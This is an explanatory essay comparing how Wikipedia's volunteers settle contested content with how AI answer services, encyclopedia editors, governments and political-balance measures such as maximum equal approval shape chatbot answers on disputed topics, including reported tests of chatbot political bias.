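# What Wikipedia's record shows about who should decide contested content in AI answers

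## How Wikipedia decides what an article says, and how an AI system decides what to answer

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started it in 2001, and it now has more than 300 language editions. Almost anyone can change almost any article, usually under a pseudonym, and no editor-in-chief approves the result. In May 2021, Wikipedia had more than 40 million registered users, of whom nearly 140,000 were active editors, according to *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023). The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation hosts the site. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the Foundation, write in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that it has no day-to-day editorial control and acts directly on the site only in rare legal or safety cases.

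An AI answer service is a chatbot or search assistant that answers questions in its own words instead of sending the reader to a page. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and the AI Overviews that Google puts above its search results. Google reported more than two billion monthly users of AI Overviews in July 2025, and OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT that October. These figures are over a year old and include use for any purpose, so they only roughly indicate how many people get their knowledge this way.

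Some questions that people ask AI systems have no agreed answer, so a person or process has to decide what the reader gets. Wikipedia's volunteers have had the same problem for 25 years. They have worked on it in public, under written rules, and have archived their arguments.

### What makes content contested

Contested content means statements that reliable sources or large groups of people disagree about, including when they disagree over whether the matter is settled.

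Two people can agree on every fact about deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions and still disagree about whether a state should ever execute murderers, because they weigh retribution and mercy differently. This is a dispute about values, and more research would not end it.

A disputed fact has a right answer, but the sources conflict about what it is. Suppose a dam collapsed in 1962. The government's inquiry counted 41 dead, while a historian who includes later deaths from contaminated water puts the toll at about 110. Better records could narrow the gap, but part of it comes from a choice about which deaths to count.

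People also disagree over whether a fact is settled at all. Medical researchers have looked many times for a link between childhood vaccines and autism, in studies of very large numbers of children, and consider it settled that vaccines do not cause autism. Many parents and some politicians consider the question open. It is hard to summarize this without taking a side, because a flat statement that vaccines do not cause autism treats the question as settled, while a sentence saying that researchers and critics disagree treats it as open.

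### The three content rules

English Wikipedia's three core content rules are verifiability, no original research, and neutral point of view. Other language editions write their own versions, and Johnson and colleagues count 126 editions with a page for the neutrality rule. The example of the invented dam shows how the three rules fit together.

An editor, Ana, thinks the article on the dam understates the number of deaths. She grew up nearby and remembers people speaking of a hundred or more. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, in its 2024 wording, she cannot use her memory to support a change, even if it is right. Readers must be able to check that a statement comes from a reliable source, meaning a publication that editors accept as support for it, and whoever adds or restores the statement must show that it does. Academic work usually ranks highest on history, medicine and science.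 Respected newspapers and book publishers qualify too. Personal websites and social media mostly do not, and neither does Wikipedia itself. Editors have no list of approved sources. They judge whether a source is reliable for the particular statement, and their summary of past decisions on much-debated sources allows exceptions.

Ana then adds the inquiry's 41 drownings to the 70 deaths from contaminated water in a regional health survey, and writes that the collapse killed 111 people. Both sources are sound and the sum is correct, but nobody has published that total. Wikipedia's no original research policy bars this, because an editor may not join a statement from one source to a statement from another to imply a conclusion that neither source contains. Simple sums are usually fine, but editors should not compare statistics that come from different methods, such as an inquiry's body count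 and a survey's estimate. The policy's own example shows why joining statements is a problem. An editor could write that the United Nations exists to keep the peace, *but* that the world has had 160 wars since its creation. Another could write that it exists to keep the peace, *and* that the world has had *only* 160 wars since. The facts are the same, but the first sentence implies failure and the second implies success.

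Finally she finds the historian's book, published by a university press, which gives a figure of about 110. Reliable sources now disagree, so the neutral point of view rule (NPOV) applies. Editors must represent all the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". For the dam, they would probably attribute each number to its source, writing that the inquiry counted 41 and the historian estimates about 110.

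This rule also covers proportion, which Wikipedians call due weight and which is often much harder to assess than tone, as Johnson and colleagues note. A view gets space according to its prominence in reliable sources, not the number of editors or members of the public who hold it. If twenty histories accept 41 and one proposes 110, the article gives 110 a clause. If the only source for 110 were a self-published pamphlet, the article would leave it out. The sources themselves need not be neutral: a government inquiry may favor the government and still be the best evidence of what the government concluded. Editors are not allowed to set the rule aside, even by agreement among themselves.

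Editors following this rule report who holds which view on the death penalty and endorse none. The vaccine question is harder. Editors may not state a seriously contested claim as fact, but they also may not present a fact as mere opinion. Johnson and colleagues give "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" as an example of the second error. Which prohibition applies depends on whether reliable sources still disagree, regardless of what the public thinks. Editors have changed how they interpret the rule on such questions over the years.

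### One dispute, from the first edit to the last resort

Ana replaces "41 people died" with "about 110 people died". Wikipedia editors make decisions by consensus, meaning agreement that they judge by the weight of argument under the rules, in principle without counting votes. Most consensus is silent, because under Wikipedia's consensus policy an edit is presumed to have consensus until someone objects. Ana's edit stands until then.

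Ben, who keeps an eye on the article, reverses the edit and leaves a note that 41 is the official figure. In Steinsson's account of a typical case, the old text then stays until the editors agree on a change. Ana must not simply restore her version. If she and Ben keep undoing each other's edits, Wikipedians call it an edit war, and either of them can lose the right to edit, even the one who is right about the dam. On English Wikipedia, an editor who makes more than three reversals on one page within 24 hours can normally expect a block.

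So the argument moves to the talk page, the public discussion page attached to each article. There the editors can decide anything about the article that the site-wide rules allow. They should argue from sources and policy, and "I just don't like it" carries practically no weight. Wikipedia's dispute resolution page requires this discussion before almost every later step, and comments in the short notes that accompany edits do not count. Many disputes end on the talk page, often in a compromise such as printing both numbers.

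Ben will not have it. He thinks the historian's method is eccentric. The two of them can now ask for outside help, and they have several ways to do so:

- A third opinion, for disputes between exactly two editors, is advice from a neutral volunteer that binds nobody.
- Noticeboards are pages where editors who know a particular rule answer questions about it. One deals only with whether a source is reliable, and Ana could ask there about the historian's book.
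- On the dispute resolution noticeboard, volunteers moderate a discussion and look for a compromise.
- A request for comment is a formal call for the wider body of editors to help settle the dispute. Someone puts a neutrally worded question on the talk page, and a bot notifies editors who have signed up to receive such requests.

Ana opens a request for comment, and over about a month fifteen editors reply. Nine want only the official figure, most of them without giving a reason. Six want both figures and cite favourable reviews of the book in history journals. An experienced editor from outside the dispute then reads the discussion, judges where consensus lies, and can decide in favour of the six. Ana may announce the discussion widely in neutral terms, but inviting only people who are likely to take her side is misconduct. Editors can reopen the question when they have new arguments, though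 someone who does so straight after losing risks a complaint of disruption. A handful of editors at one article cannot exempt it from rules that the wider community has accepted.

If the discussion produces no consensus, the article usually keeps the version it had before the proposed change, which here means 41 alone. Ben gets his way because his text was there first, without having had the better argument. Steinsson describes the decision procedures as biased towards a conservative status quo, and this default is a large part of that bias. There are exceptions. If the disputed sentence accused a living engineer of faking inspections, a lack of consensus would often lead to its removal, even if it had been in the article for years. Editors also remove disputed external links and any text they suspect of breaching copyright. But when they debate deleting a whole article and reach no consensus,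 the article normally stays.

Suppose Ana wins, the article now gives both numbers, and Ben keeps deleting the second one. This is now a conduct problem, and Ana can take it to an administrator, an editor chosen by other editors. The administrator can block Ben or lock the page against changes for a while. Administrators can also enforce policy, for example by removing an unsupported accusation against a living person, but they will not rule on whether the dam killed 41 people or 110.

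The Arbitration Committee is an elected panel that rules on editors' conduct in the worst disputes. It takes a case only after the other steps have failed, and the people who bring the case must show that they tried them. Its decisions are binding and can override consensus. It can ban an editor from a topic or the whole site and rule on how a policy applies, but it does not settle questions of content. The Wikimedia Foundation has legal control of the site and can overrule everyone, but it seldom does.

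So no one with power over editors decides the death toll at any point. That power does affect the text indirectly, because a ban changes who is left to argue. How well these procedures work is a separate question from how they were designed.

### Where an AI answer gets its shape

Suppose a reader skips the article and asks a chatbot how many people the dam collapse killed. Usually nobody has written the answer in advance. The language model behind the chatbot generates it word by word, and its content depends on decisions that different people made at different times.

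Much of what an AI system answers goes back to its training text. The developer, the company that trains the model and sets the rules for its answers, collects an enormous body of writing from the web, books and other sources. It then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well which word comes next. If nearly every page about the dam gives 41, the model will tend to produce 41. Frequency plays roughly the role that due weight plays on Wikipedia, but it is a poor substitute because a number that a thousand careless websites copied from one another can outweigh a careful book. Developers try to correct for this by filtering out bad text and showing the model good text more often. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early language model, OpenAI reported that Wikipedia was about 0.6% of the text it had collected but 3% of what the model saw in training. Developers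 control this mixture, within the limits of what people have written, but those behind the leading models now publish much less about it, so outsiders see little of it.

After that stage, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In later training, people or other AI models grade sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers with high grades. Written rules guide the grading. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model, Claude. Such rules can address contested content directly, for instance by requiring several perspectives on a political question and a plain statement where the evidence is strong. Company staff write the rules and can change them. Training only makes a model tend to follow the rules, so it can depart from them on a particular question without anyone intending it.

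The service also places instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question, and the user normally does not see them. The system prompt can set the tone, rule out topics or direct the model towards some kinds of source and away from others. The developer writes the system prompt for its own chatbot, and other companies that build products on the same model write their own within limits the developer sets. Some companies publish theirs. Changing a system prompt takes minutes and needs no retraining, so a few employees can alter the answers that millions of people get that same day.

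Finally, many services search the web when a reader asks a question. The service turns the question into a search, fetches some pages and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model then composes an answer from those pages and its training. If the search returns the Wikipedia article, the reader may get both figures. If it returns a summary of the inquiry, the reader probably gets 41. Several parties share control of this step. The search engine's operator ranks the pages, the developer can favour or exclude sites, and site owners can block the programs that collect pages. The process has no equivalent of the ban on original research. A model that has been given the inquiry and the health survey may well add 41 to 70 and report 111 dead, as Ana did, unless the developer has trained it not to.

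Users also have some influence through their wording and the earlier conversation, and most services pick among likely words partly at random. Two people who ask about the dam may therefore get different numbers, so Ana and Ben have no single text to argue over. Ana can tell the chatbot that it is wrong, which may change the answer in her own conversation but not the one the next person gets. She can also press a feedback button, and the developer may or may not use her feedback in later training.

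### What AI services take from Wikipedia

AI systems use Wikipedia's text both in training and when they answer. Johnson and colleagues count more than 15 billion views of Wikipedia's articles a month on the site itself, and they add that the open text has become a valuable source of data for language models. It has been a prime source of training data for models such as GPT and Claude, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). A change to the dam article can therefore reach people who never open it, quickly if an AI service fetches the page and more slowly if the next model is trained on it.

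Meanwhile, Computing reported that Wikipedia's human page views between March and August 2025 were 8% below those of the same months in 2024. The 8% figure appeared again in June 2026 in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026), which carried an interview Wales gave to the news agency AFP. The article gives no period for the figure, so this is probably the earlier measurement and not a second fall. Wales called the drop "meaningful" but "not a disaster". Any such count depends on telling people from bots, which has become harder. The Foundation found that a spike in visits from Brazil in May 2025 came from bots.

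AI's share of the fall is less certain. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the Foundation blames chatbots trained on its articles and search engines that summarise them, and it warns that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. The Foundation has an interest in blaming AI, and it has also blamed social media. A University of Washington paper, described in Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026), estimated that AI Overviews cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the metric. Search referrals are not the same as total page views, so the estimate does not explain five points of the eight-point fall, but it does suggest that AI summaries account for a real share of the loss.

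Wales expects the pattern to go further. Speaking at Wikimania (2026), the yearly conference of Wikipedia's volunteers, he described a person who used to look at three or four articles a month and may soon look at none, while an AI agent on that person's computer reads fifty. He wants AI companies to pay towards the cost of serving these requests. Several large technology firms have signed agreements to do so, and Wikipedia has begun to block some of the others. Netha Hussain, a physician who edits medical articles, was on the same panel. She said AI services show her work to many people, but those people do not see the citations or the edit button, or come to the talk pages, and she has fewer people to ask when she wants a second opinion on a source.

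## The cases for volunteers, professional editors and AI developers as the deciders

When a chatbot says that a dam collapse killed 41 people, the number may come from a Wikipedia article that volunteers argued over, but the developer shaped how the model uses it. Volunteers, professional encyclopedia editors, developers and governments each have a case for deciding what the chatbot should say, but few of them have argued it directly. Jimmy Wales mostly defends Wikipedia's procedure against politicians and contrasts it with social media, and encyclopedia editors are used to defending articles, so their arguments have to be extended somewhat to cover AI answers.

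### Volunteers who argue in public

Wales's case rests on trust. He made it in a December 2025 Lawfare podcast, DiResta, Wales and Patja's *Wikipedia, Ref-Working, and the Battle Over Reality* (2025), in conversation with Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University. One of his examples is Facebook's fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations ruled on whether posts were true. Wales says he opposes misinformation, but he "wasn't that unhappy" when Facebook ended the programme. He thought the checkers mostly did a good job, but the process was "a bit top down" and too hard to see into, and people did not trust it. Wikipedia puts a notice on an article when editors dispute its neutrality. Wales jokes that the New York Times should also warn readers when its journalists fought over whether to run a story.

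Wales also thinks an open process is harder to corrupt. Because editors do not settle content by vote, a hundred unknown accounts that all make the same point are likely to be blocked. The editor-in-chief of a magazine in Russia once told Wales that he could get what he wanted into Wikipedia by paying a few editors a hundred dollars each. Wales replied that the other editors would ask the paid ones for their sources, and that the magazine was the easier target because the government could tell its editor-in-chief what to write.

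Wales regards participation as a "fundamental human right", apart from its effect on accuracy. Wikipedia gets most of its money from small donors, who he says would be angry if the site joined in censorship, whereas a company might lose a whole national market over one post.

All of this depends on who takes part. Wales wants people from every side who "care more about the values of Wikipedia than about the culture wars". He complains that Elon Musk's claim that left-wing activists have taken over Wikipedia discourages thoughtful conservatives from joining and makes the activists feel welcome. If he is right, accusing a project of being one-sided can help make it so, and letting anyone take part doesn't guarantee a mix of views.

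A stronger criticism is that nobody elected the volunteers, most of them use pseudonyms, and a reader who is misled has no one to hold responsible. Their discussions are public, but outsiders have trouble following them. Wales admits that journalists struggle to read a talk page, because "all the voices look completely equal" to someone who cannot tell a respected editor from a habitual complainer. DiResta, who has followed several disputes, found the arguments scattered across edit notes, article talk pages and the editors' personal talk pages.

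Volunteers answer that an editor's identity matters little when every statement needs a published source, and that anyone who doubts the result can check the source or join the argument. This is an empirical claim, and Wales supports it with experience and anecdotes but no measurements.

AI answers raise a further difficulty, because a chatbot produces no shared page for volunteers to argue over. Wales does not propose that volunteers govern chatbots. He wants AI to do tedious work on Wikipedia, such as finding a dead link and suggesting a replacement source, and a person to judge whether the source supports the sentence. He opposes sending AI text straight to Wikipedia's readers because models still hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible but false statements. AI answer services do send AI text straight to their readers. Volunteers could influence those answers only indirectly,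 by writing the articles the services draw on, as they already do, or by arguing in public over the developer's rules, which developers don't have to allow.

### Editors who answer for the text

Readers of professional encyclopedias are expected to trust particular people. Britannica commissions specialists and has staff editors check their work. The national encyclopedias of Norway and Denmark, Store Norske Leksikon and Lex, put academics in charge of the subjects they know. Readers can find out who has to answer for a mistake, even if they lack the time or knowledge to follow a Wikipedia talk page.

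*Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) reports that Store Norske Leksikon experimented with its own chatbot but declined to launch it because current models "hallucinate too much" for the encyclopedia to put its name to the answers. The encyclopedia's editors also ban AI-written articles, reasoning that a language model predicts probable words and does not check them against primary sources. Lex has a similar ban but lets its staff use AI internally, with human review. English Wikipedia's editors adopted much the same position in March 2026, by 44 to 2, so volunteers and professionals agree that people should write the articles.

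Those bans do not cover how a chatbot should present the articles to readers, and few encyclopedias have published anything on that. Britannica and Sweden's Nationalencyklopedin both run public chatbots. As of spring 2026, neither had published editorial rules for its chatbot, though the Swedish encyclopedia was apparently working on a policy.

Professional editors can read an article before it appears, but no staff could read every answer from a chatbot, which writes a new one for each question. Enni and colleagues, at the universities of Aarhus and Copenhagen, accept this and propose that editors instead write the standard the system must follow. They tried the idea with a Nordic online encyclopedia that they do not name.

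### Encyclopedia editors write rules for a chatbot

Before the editors joined, the project had decided that the chatbot would answer only from the encyclopedia's articles, decline questions those articles didn't cover, and prioritize the most relevant material over complete coverage. The editors' job was to decide how it should write.

In late 2025, four senior editors who help train new colleagues met a project manager and a researcher. The editors worried most that some articles were out of date or contradicted each other, and that the chatbot might use a bad article as readily as a good one. They also found the chatbot's prose too academic for the site's mostly young users. But they could not turn their sense of the right tone into instructions that a system could follow without an editor checking each answer.

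In the second workshop, in spring 2026, the researchers took a different approach and gave the editors text to edit, because experienced editors often recognise a bad sentence at once but cannot state beforehand the rule it breaks. Four editors, three of them from the first workshop, each picked three answers from a set of 20 that an earlier version of the chatbot had given to real users, and edited them at home. At the workshop they presented their changes, and the group wrote down the principle behind each one. The researchers then brought out four deliberately provocative answers generated with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. One was in plain factual language, one told a popular-science story, one addressed middle-school pupils as a friend would, and one imitated social media, with emojis. The editors had to justify every change by a principle on the list or amend the list.

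When the editors discussed the real answers, they talked mostly about content. An answer about a form of neurodivergence contained nothing false, but it left out context that a reader would need to keep it from confirming a prejudice. The editors wanted it longer and more complex. As one said, "you have to consider the chatbot to be part of the encyclopedia". They also disliked answers that put the conclusion at the end. A user who asked about train departures had to read some history and geography of the stations before learning that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask.

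The provocative answers shifted the discussion to tone. The editors thought the information was well chosen but rejected the tone almost viscerally. They did not want the chatbot to call the reader "you", guess at what the reader knew, tell stories or chat. Tone had come up at both earlier stages, but the editors had not managed to put these objections into words. This is decent evidence that the method draws out rules that an interview would not.

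They settled on five values: respect the reader's time, give context, explain things well, do not talk down, and keep a neutral and measured tone. Under these they wrote twelve rules. An answer should open with a summary, show how the system understood the question, define its main concepts, and give the time and place of historical facts. It should avoid emotional or value judgements and figurative language. The project then rewrote the chatbot's output as impersonal, third-person text with a lead paragraph, which was much closer to an encyclopedia article than the researchers had expected. The encyclopedia's managers cared more about reaching younger and less educated readers and would have accepted a looser style. In one editor's view, "it's okay for us to require our reader put in some work".

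The study shows that editors can do this kind of work, but not that the work improves the answers. Five editors at one institution took part, and the researchers assessed their own method. Nobody measured whether readers understood or trusted the new answers more than the old ones.

It also does less for contested content than the word "neutral" in the fifth value suggests, because none of the twelve rules covers a conflict between sources. If the encyclopedia had an article on Ana's dam, the chatbot would give the year and the region, avoid calling the collapse a tragedy, and report whichever death toll the article gave. The editors would still decide between 41 and 110 when writing the article. That works for a chatbot that answers only from articles its own institution has edited, but ChatGPT takes questions on everything and has no edited article for most of them.

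Enni and colleagues acknowledge a second limit, which is that the editors influenced the design but had no power over it. The managers own the project and can override the standard or quietly neglect it. The researchers would make editors co-owners, have them review the chatbot's answers regularly, and allow changes to the standard only through a formal editorial process. An encyclopedia might agree to that because its reputation depends on its editors' reputation. An AI company that hired the same editors as advisers would have less reason to give up that control. The workshops also included no readers, and the managers' disagreement with the editors suggests that readers might have asked for something else.

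### The developers' rules

One argument for developers is that they, unlike the other candidates, cannot avoid deciding. Training itself affects what a model says about abortion or immigration. Enni and colleagues, who would like institutions to have more control, acknowledge that few could afford to build a competitive model, and that a model bought from a technology company is already at least partly fitted to that company's values. If a developer wrote no rules for political questions, the answers would depend on the mixture of web pages in the training data and the instincts of its graders. Anthropic once did something like this with the broad goals of helpfulness and harmlessness. In an early paper that Enni and colleagues quote, its researchers wrote that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

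The other argument for letting developers decide is that they can apply one rule to every conversation and test it on thousands of questions before release, which volunteers and editors have no means of doing.

According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic uses its chatbot's system prompt to instruct Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be factually accurate on any topic. If a user asks for the best case for a position, Claude should usually make it in terms that the position's supporters would recognise as their own. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should represent several perspectives. Anthropic also trains Claude towards written character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) ties this approach to Claude's constitution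 and summarises it as treating political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour.

OpenAI's published position starts from the sentence "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Its Model Spec makes objectivity the default and leaves the user in control. To make that measurable, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides bias into five kinds:

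- dismissing the user's viewpoint as illegitimate
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user did not ask for one side
- refusing a political question without a good reason

Each company's rules leave a judgement open. Anthropic's model should give several perspectives where consensus is lacking, so somebody has to decide whether it is lacking on vaccines and autism. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage where the viewpoints are "legitimate", which leaves somebody to judge which viewpoints qualify. Wikipedia's editors debate such questions in public, but neither company explains in its post who settles them or what they consult.

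### How the developers test themselves

Anthropic tests whether a model treats opposing political sides alike by sending it two requests on the same topic, such as one for an essay in favour of Republican health policy and one for an essay in favour of the Democratic alternative. Another AI model grades the two answers together. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points, the pair scores badly. The grader separately counts refusals and answers that acknowledge the opposing view. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and Anthropic has published the questions and the grading instructions.

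In November 2025, Anthropic tested AI models for even-handedness, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Musk's Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as tied. The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompts and GPT-5 without one, and found that system prompts can change the score appreciably.

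The scores rose in 2026. In its July safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the previous model was more likely to make a fuller case for one side, or to attach disclaimers to only one side, when users asked for persuasive essays. In September, Anthropic reported a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain in score came from requests to persuade the user and to write funny stories with a political point.

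OpenAI instead has GPT-5 score each answer by itself against its five kinds of bias, from 0 to 1, where lower scores mean less bias. It wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On the US border, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins by saying the country is being invaded. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, the worst of which had scored 0.138. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and a moderate amount on charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

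OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. That figure includes answers about subjects such as recipes and computer code, so it does not measure how often answers about politics show bias.

In both tests the company wrote the questions, defined the fault and supplied the grader. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Models may grade more consistently than people, or they may share the same blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one kind of disagreement, in which GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one of the answers was polite and neutral but had not done what the user asked. Whether that counts as bias depends on the definition, and Anthropic writes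 that no agreed definition exists and that other measures might give quite different results.

### What outsiders found

Other measures gave different results. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to the models behind the main chatbots. It modelled the test on work by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had written more than two dozen questions that people might ask a chatbot. According to Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly all its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, on average.

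This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that its models stay close to objective on neutral questions, since OpenAI itself counts giving only one side's arguments as a fault. Differences in model version and question wording may explain part of the gap. The Post used far fewer questions but had less reason than OpenAI to want a good score, and its result is a strong reason not to treat OpenAI's as settled.

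In a cruder test in October, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair point, and the question also ruled out the balanced answer that both companies' customers would normally want. But other firms build their products on that interface. Anthropic also notes that customers who use Claude through its developer interface need not follow its even-handedness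 rules and can give the model their own perspective. A developer's rules therefore apply most firmly to its own chatbot and more loosely to other products that run on the same model.

The Convovo test also covered the choice of sources during web searches, which OpenAI had left out of its evaluation. Grok's searches returned posts from X, Musk's social network, for 41% of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide for 39%.

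Findings from Sweden came closer to the developers' picture. A team led from Chalmers University of Technology had six models write about 148,000 texts, including opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues before the 2026 election, and compared them with the parties' positions. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," said Bastiaan Bruinsma in Chalmers' *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). GPT's texts were notably neutral and balanced. Grok was the exception, deviating markedly on migration, crime and gender. The political middle differs between Sweden and the United States, however, so a model in the Swedish middle could still look left-leaning to Americans.

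These tests weaken the claim that developers apply rules evenly. Even if each company treats its own users alike, two companies can give opposite advice to voters in the same district, possibly because of what an owner wants. There is better support for the claim that developers can fix a slant when they try, which makes a persistent slant harder to excuse. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt makes many of the models more neutral and more trusted, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

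A deeper objection is about procedure, and it would hold even if every test came out well. In *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, a paper about AI in education, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a marked answer. A student who thinks the teacher is wrong can ask another teacher, look in a textbook or appeal, and the teacher is responsible for the mark. A student whom a chatbot has marked wrong has none of this. The researchers argue that companies are good at managing risk and coordinating their staff but "lack procedures for adjudicating contested epistemic claims", that is, for settling disputes about what is true or known. They want communities of experts to keep an open record, which others can inspect and revise, of how an educational system organises its subject.

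Developers have taken some steps in that direction. Anthropic has published its test for anyone to run, and in April 2026 it was working with three outside groups, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University and the Foundation for American Innovation, on a review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression. Outsiders can use this openness to find faults but still cannot correct them. On Wikipedia, Ana could take the dam's death toll to a request for comment and win against an established editor, but no developer offers her anything comparable.

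### Governments as customers

Unlike volunteers or encyclopedia editors, a government can impose conditions on a developer, and voters who dislike the conditions can remove the government. A Trump administration executive order of July 2025 lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers factual accuracy and candour about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Sellers can meet much of the second principle by disclosing, for instance, the system prompt or test results. In October 2025 companies still had no clear way to comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). That December the White House budget office told agencies to write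 the principles into their contracts for language models.

The order does not apply to the chatbots that the public uses, but it may still influence them, because companies have little wish to maintain separate models for officials and everyone else. When Anthropic published its even-handedness results, Fortune (2025) described the company as stressing its neutrality while the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". The timing alone is weak evidence of the order's influence, because Anthropic had been reporting tests for political bias since February 2025, five months before the order.

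The case for such conditions assumes that officials can define neutrality without writing their own politics into it. The order is evidence against that, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must not favour, which takes a side in a dispute that still divides Americans. Schaul reports that Democrats feared the order would tilt AI to the right. Wales objects to officials pressuring reference works at all. He said of a federal prosecutor's letter to Wikipedia, "That is not the role of government whatsoever". He would let a government raise a concern on a talk page under its own name, where editors could weigh it like anyone else's.

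Supporters of the order can answer that any buyer may specify what it buys, and that an elected government has a better mandate to do so than a company's policy staff. But a new president would have the same mandate after the next election, and could keep the neutrality principle, replace the example with one that offends the other party, and require the same companies to comply.

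## The cases for approval across political divides and for several rival accounts

Volunteers, professional editors, developers and governments would each settle on one text, and they disagree about who should have the final say. Two other proposals give no one the final say. One would let people on opposing sides rate the answers and keep the one most acceptable to both sides. The other would publish several accounts of the same subject and let readers choose.

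### An answer that both sides can accept

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, states the first proposal most clearly in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He writes that a system should answer a question on a controversial topic in the way that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage of each side approving. He calls this maximum equal approval. A survey to measure approval would ask people whether the answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the answer they wanted, so an opponent of abortion could approve of an answer that also makes the case for legal abortion.

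Suppose a developer drafts three answers to a question about abortion and surveys both sides. The first draft wins approval from 80% of one side and 50% of the other, the second from 60% of each, and the third from 45% of each. The first has the highest combined approval, but under Stray's rule the developer would choose the second, because a 20-point gain on one side does not make up for a 10-point loss on the other. The third is as even as the second, but both sides like it less.

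*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the rule precise. It first discards any answer if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, which here consists of the first two drafts. The rule then selects the answer on the frontier with the smallest approval gap between the sides. This is the second draft, which has no gap, while the first has a gap of 30 points.

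If developers could try endless variations of wording, the frontier would normally contain exactly one answer with no gap between the two sides' approval, and other sensible measures of balance would select it too. With only a few drafts, the measures can select different ones. Suppose one draft has 90% approval from one side and 58% from the other, while a second has 57% and 59%. The smallest-gap rule selects the second draft, which lowers the first side's approval by 33 points and raises the other's by one. A rule based only on the less satisfied side's approval would select the first draft. In the researchers' data, the choice of measure made little difference.

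Stray's model for AI systems is mediators, who try to keep the trust of every party without claiming that the parties are equally right. He rejected simpler rules. An AI system trained to leave people's opinions unchanged would have to hide good arguments, because good arguments change minds. A system that stated only facts could still mislead by choosing which facts to include.

He also describes the rule as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view. The resemblance is only partial, because Wikipedia weighs views by their prominence in reliable sources, while Stray's rule counts people. The two would probably lead to similar text on abortion, but the text could differ on vaccines and autism.

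In the 2026 study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 value-laden issues, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. The researchers took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some highly charged, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence on trade-offs. Each participant gave a position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these ratings to scores from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.68 is an average strength of approval, not the share of people who approved.

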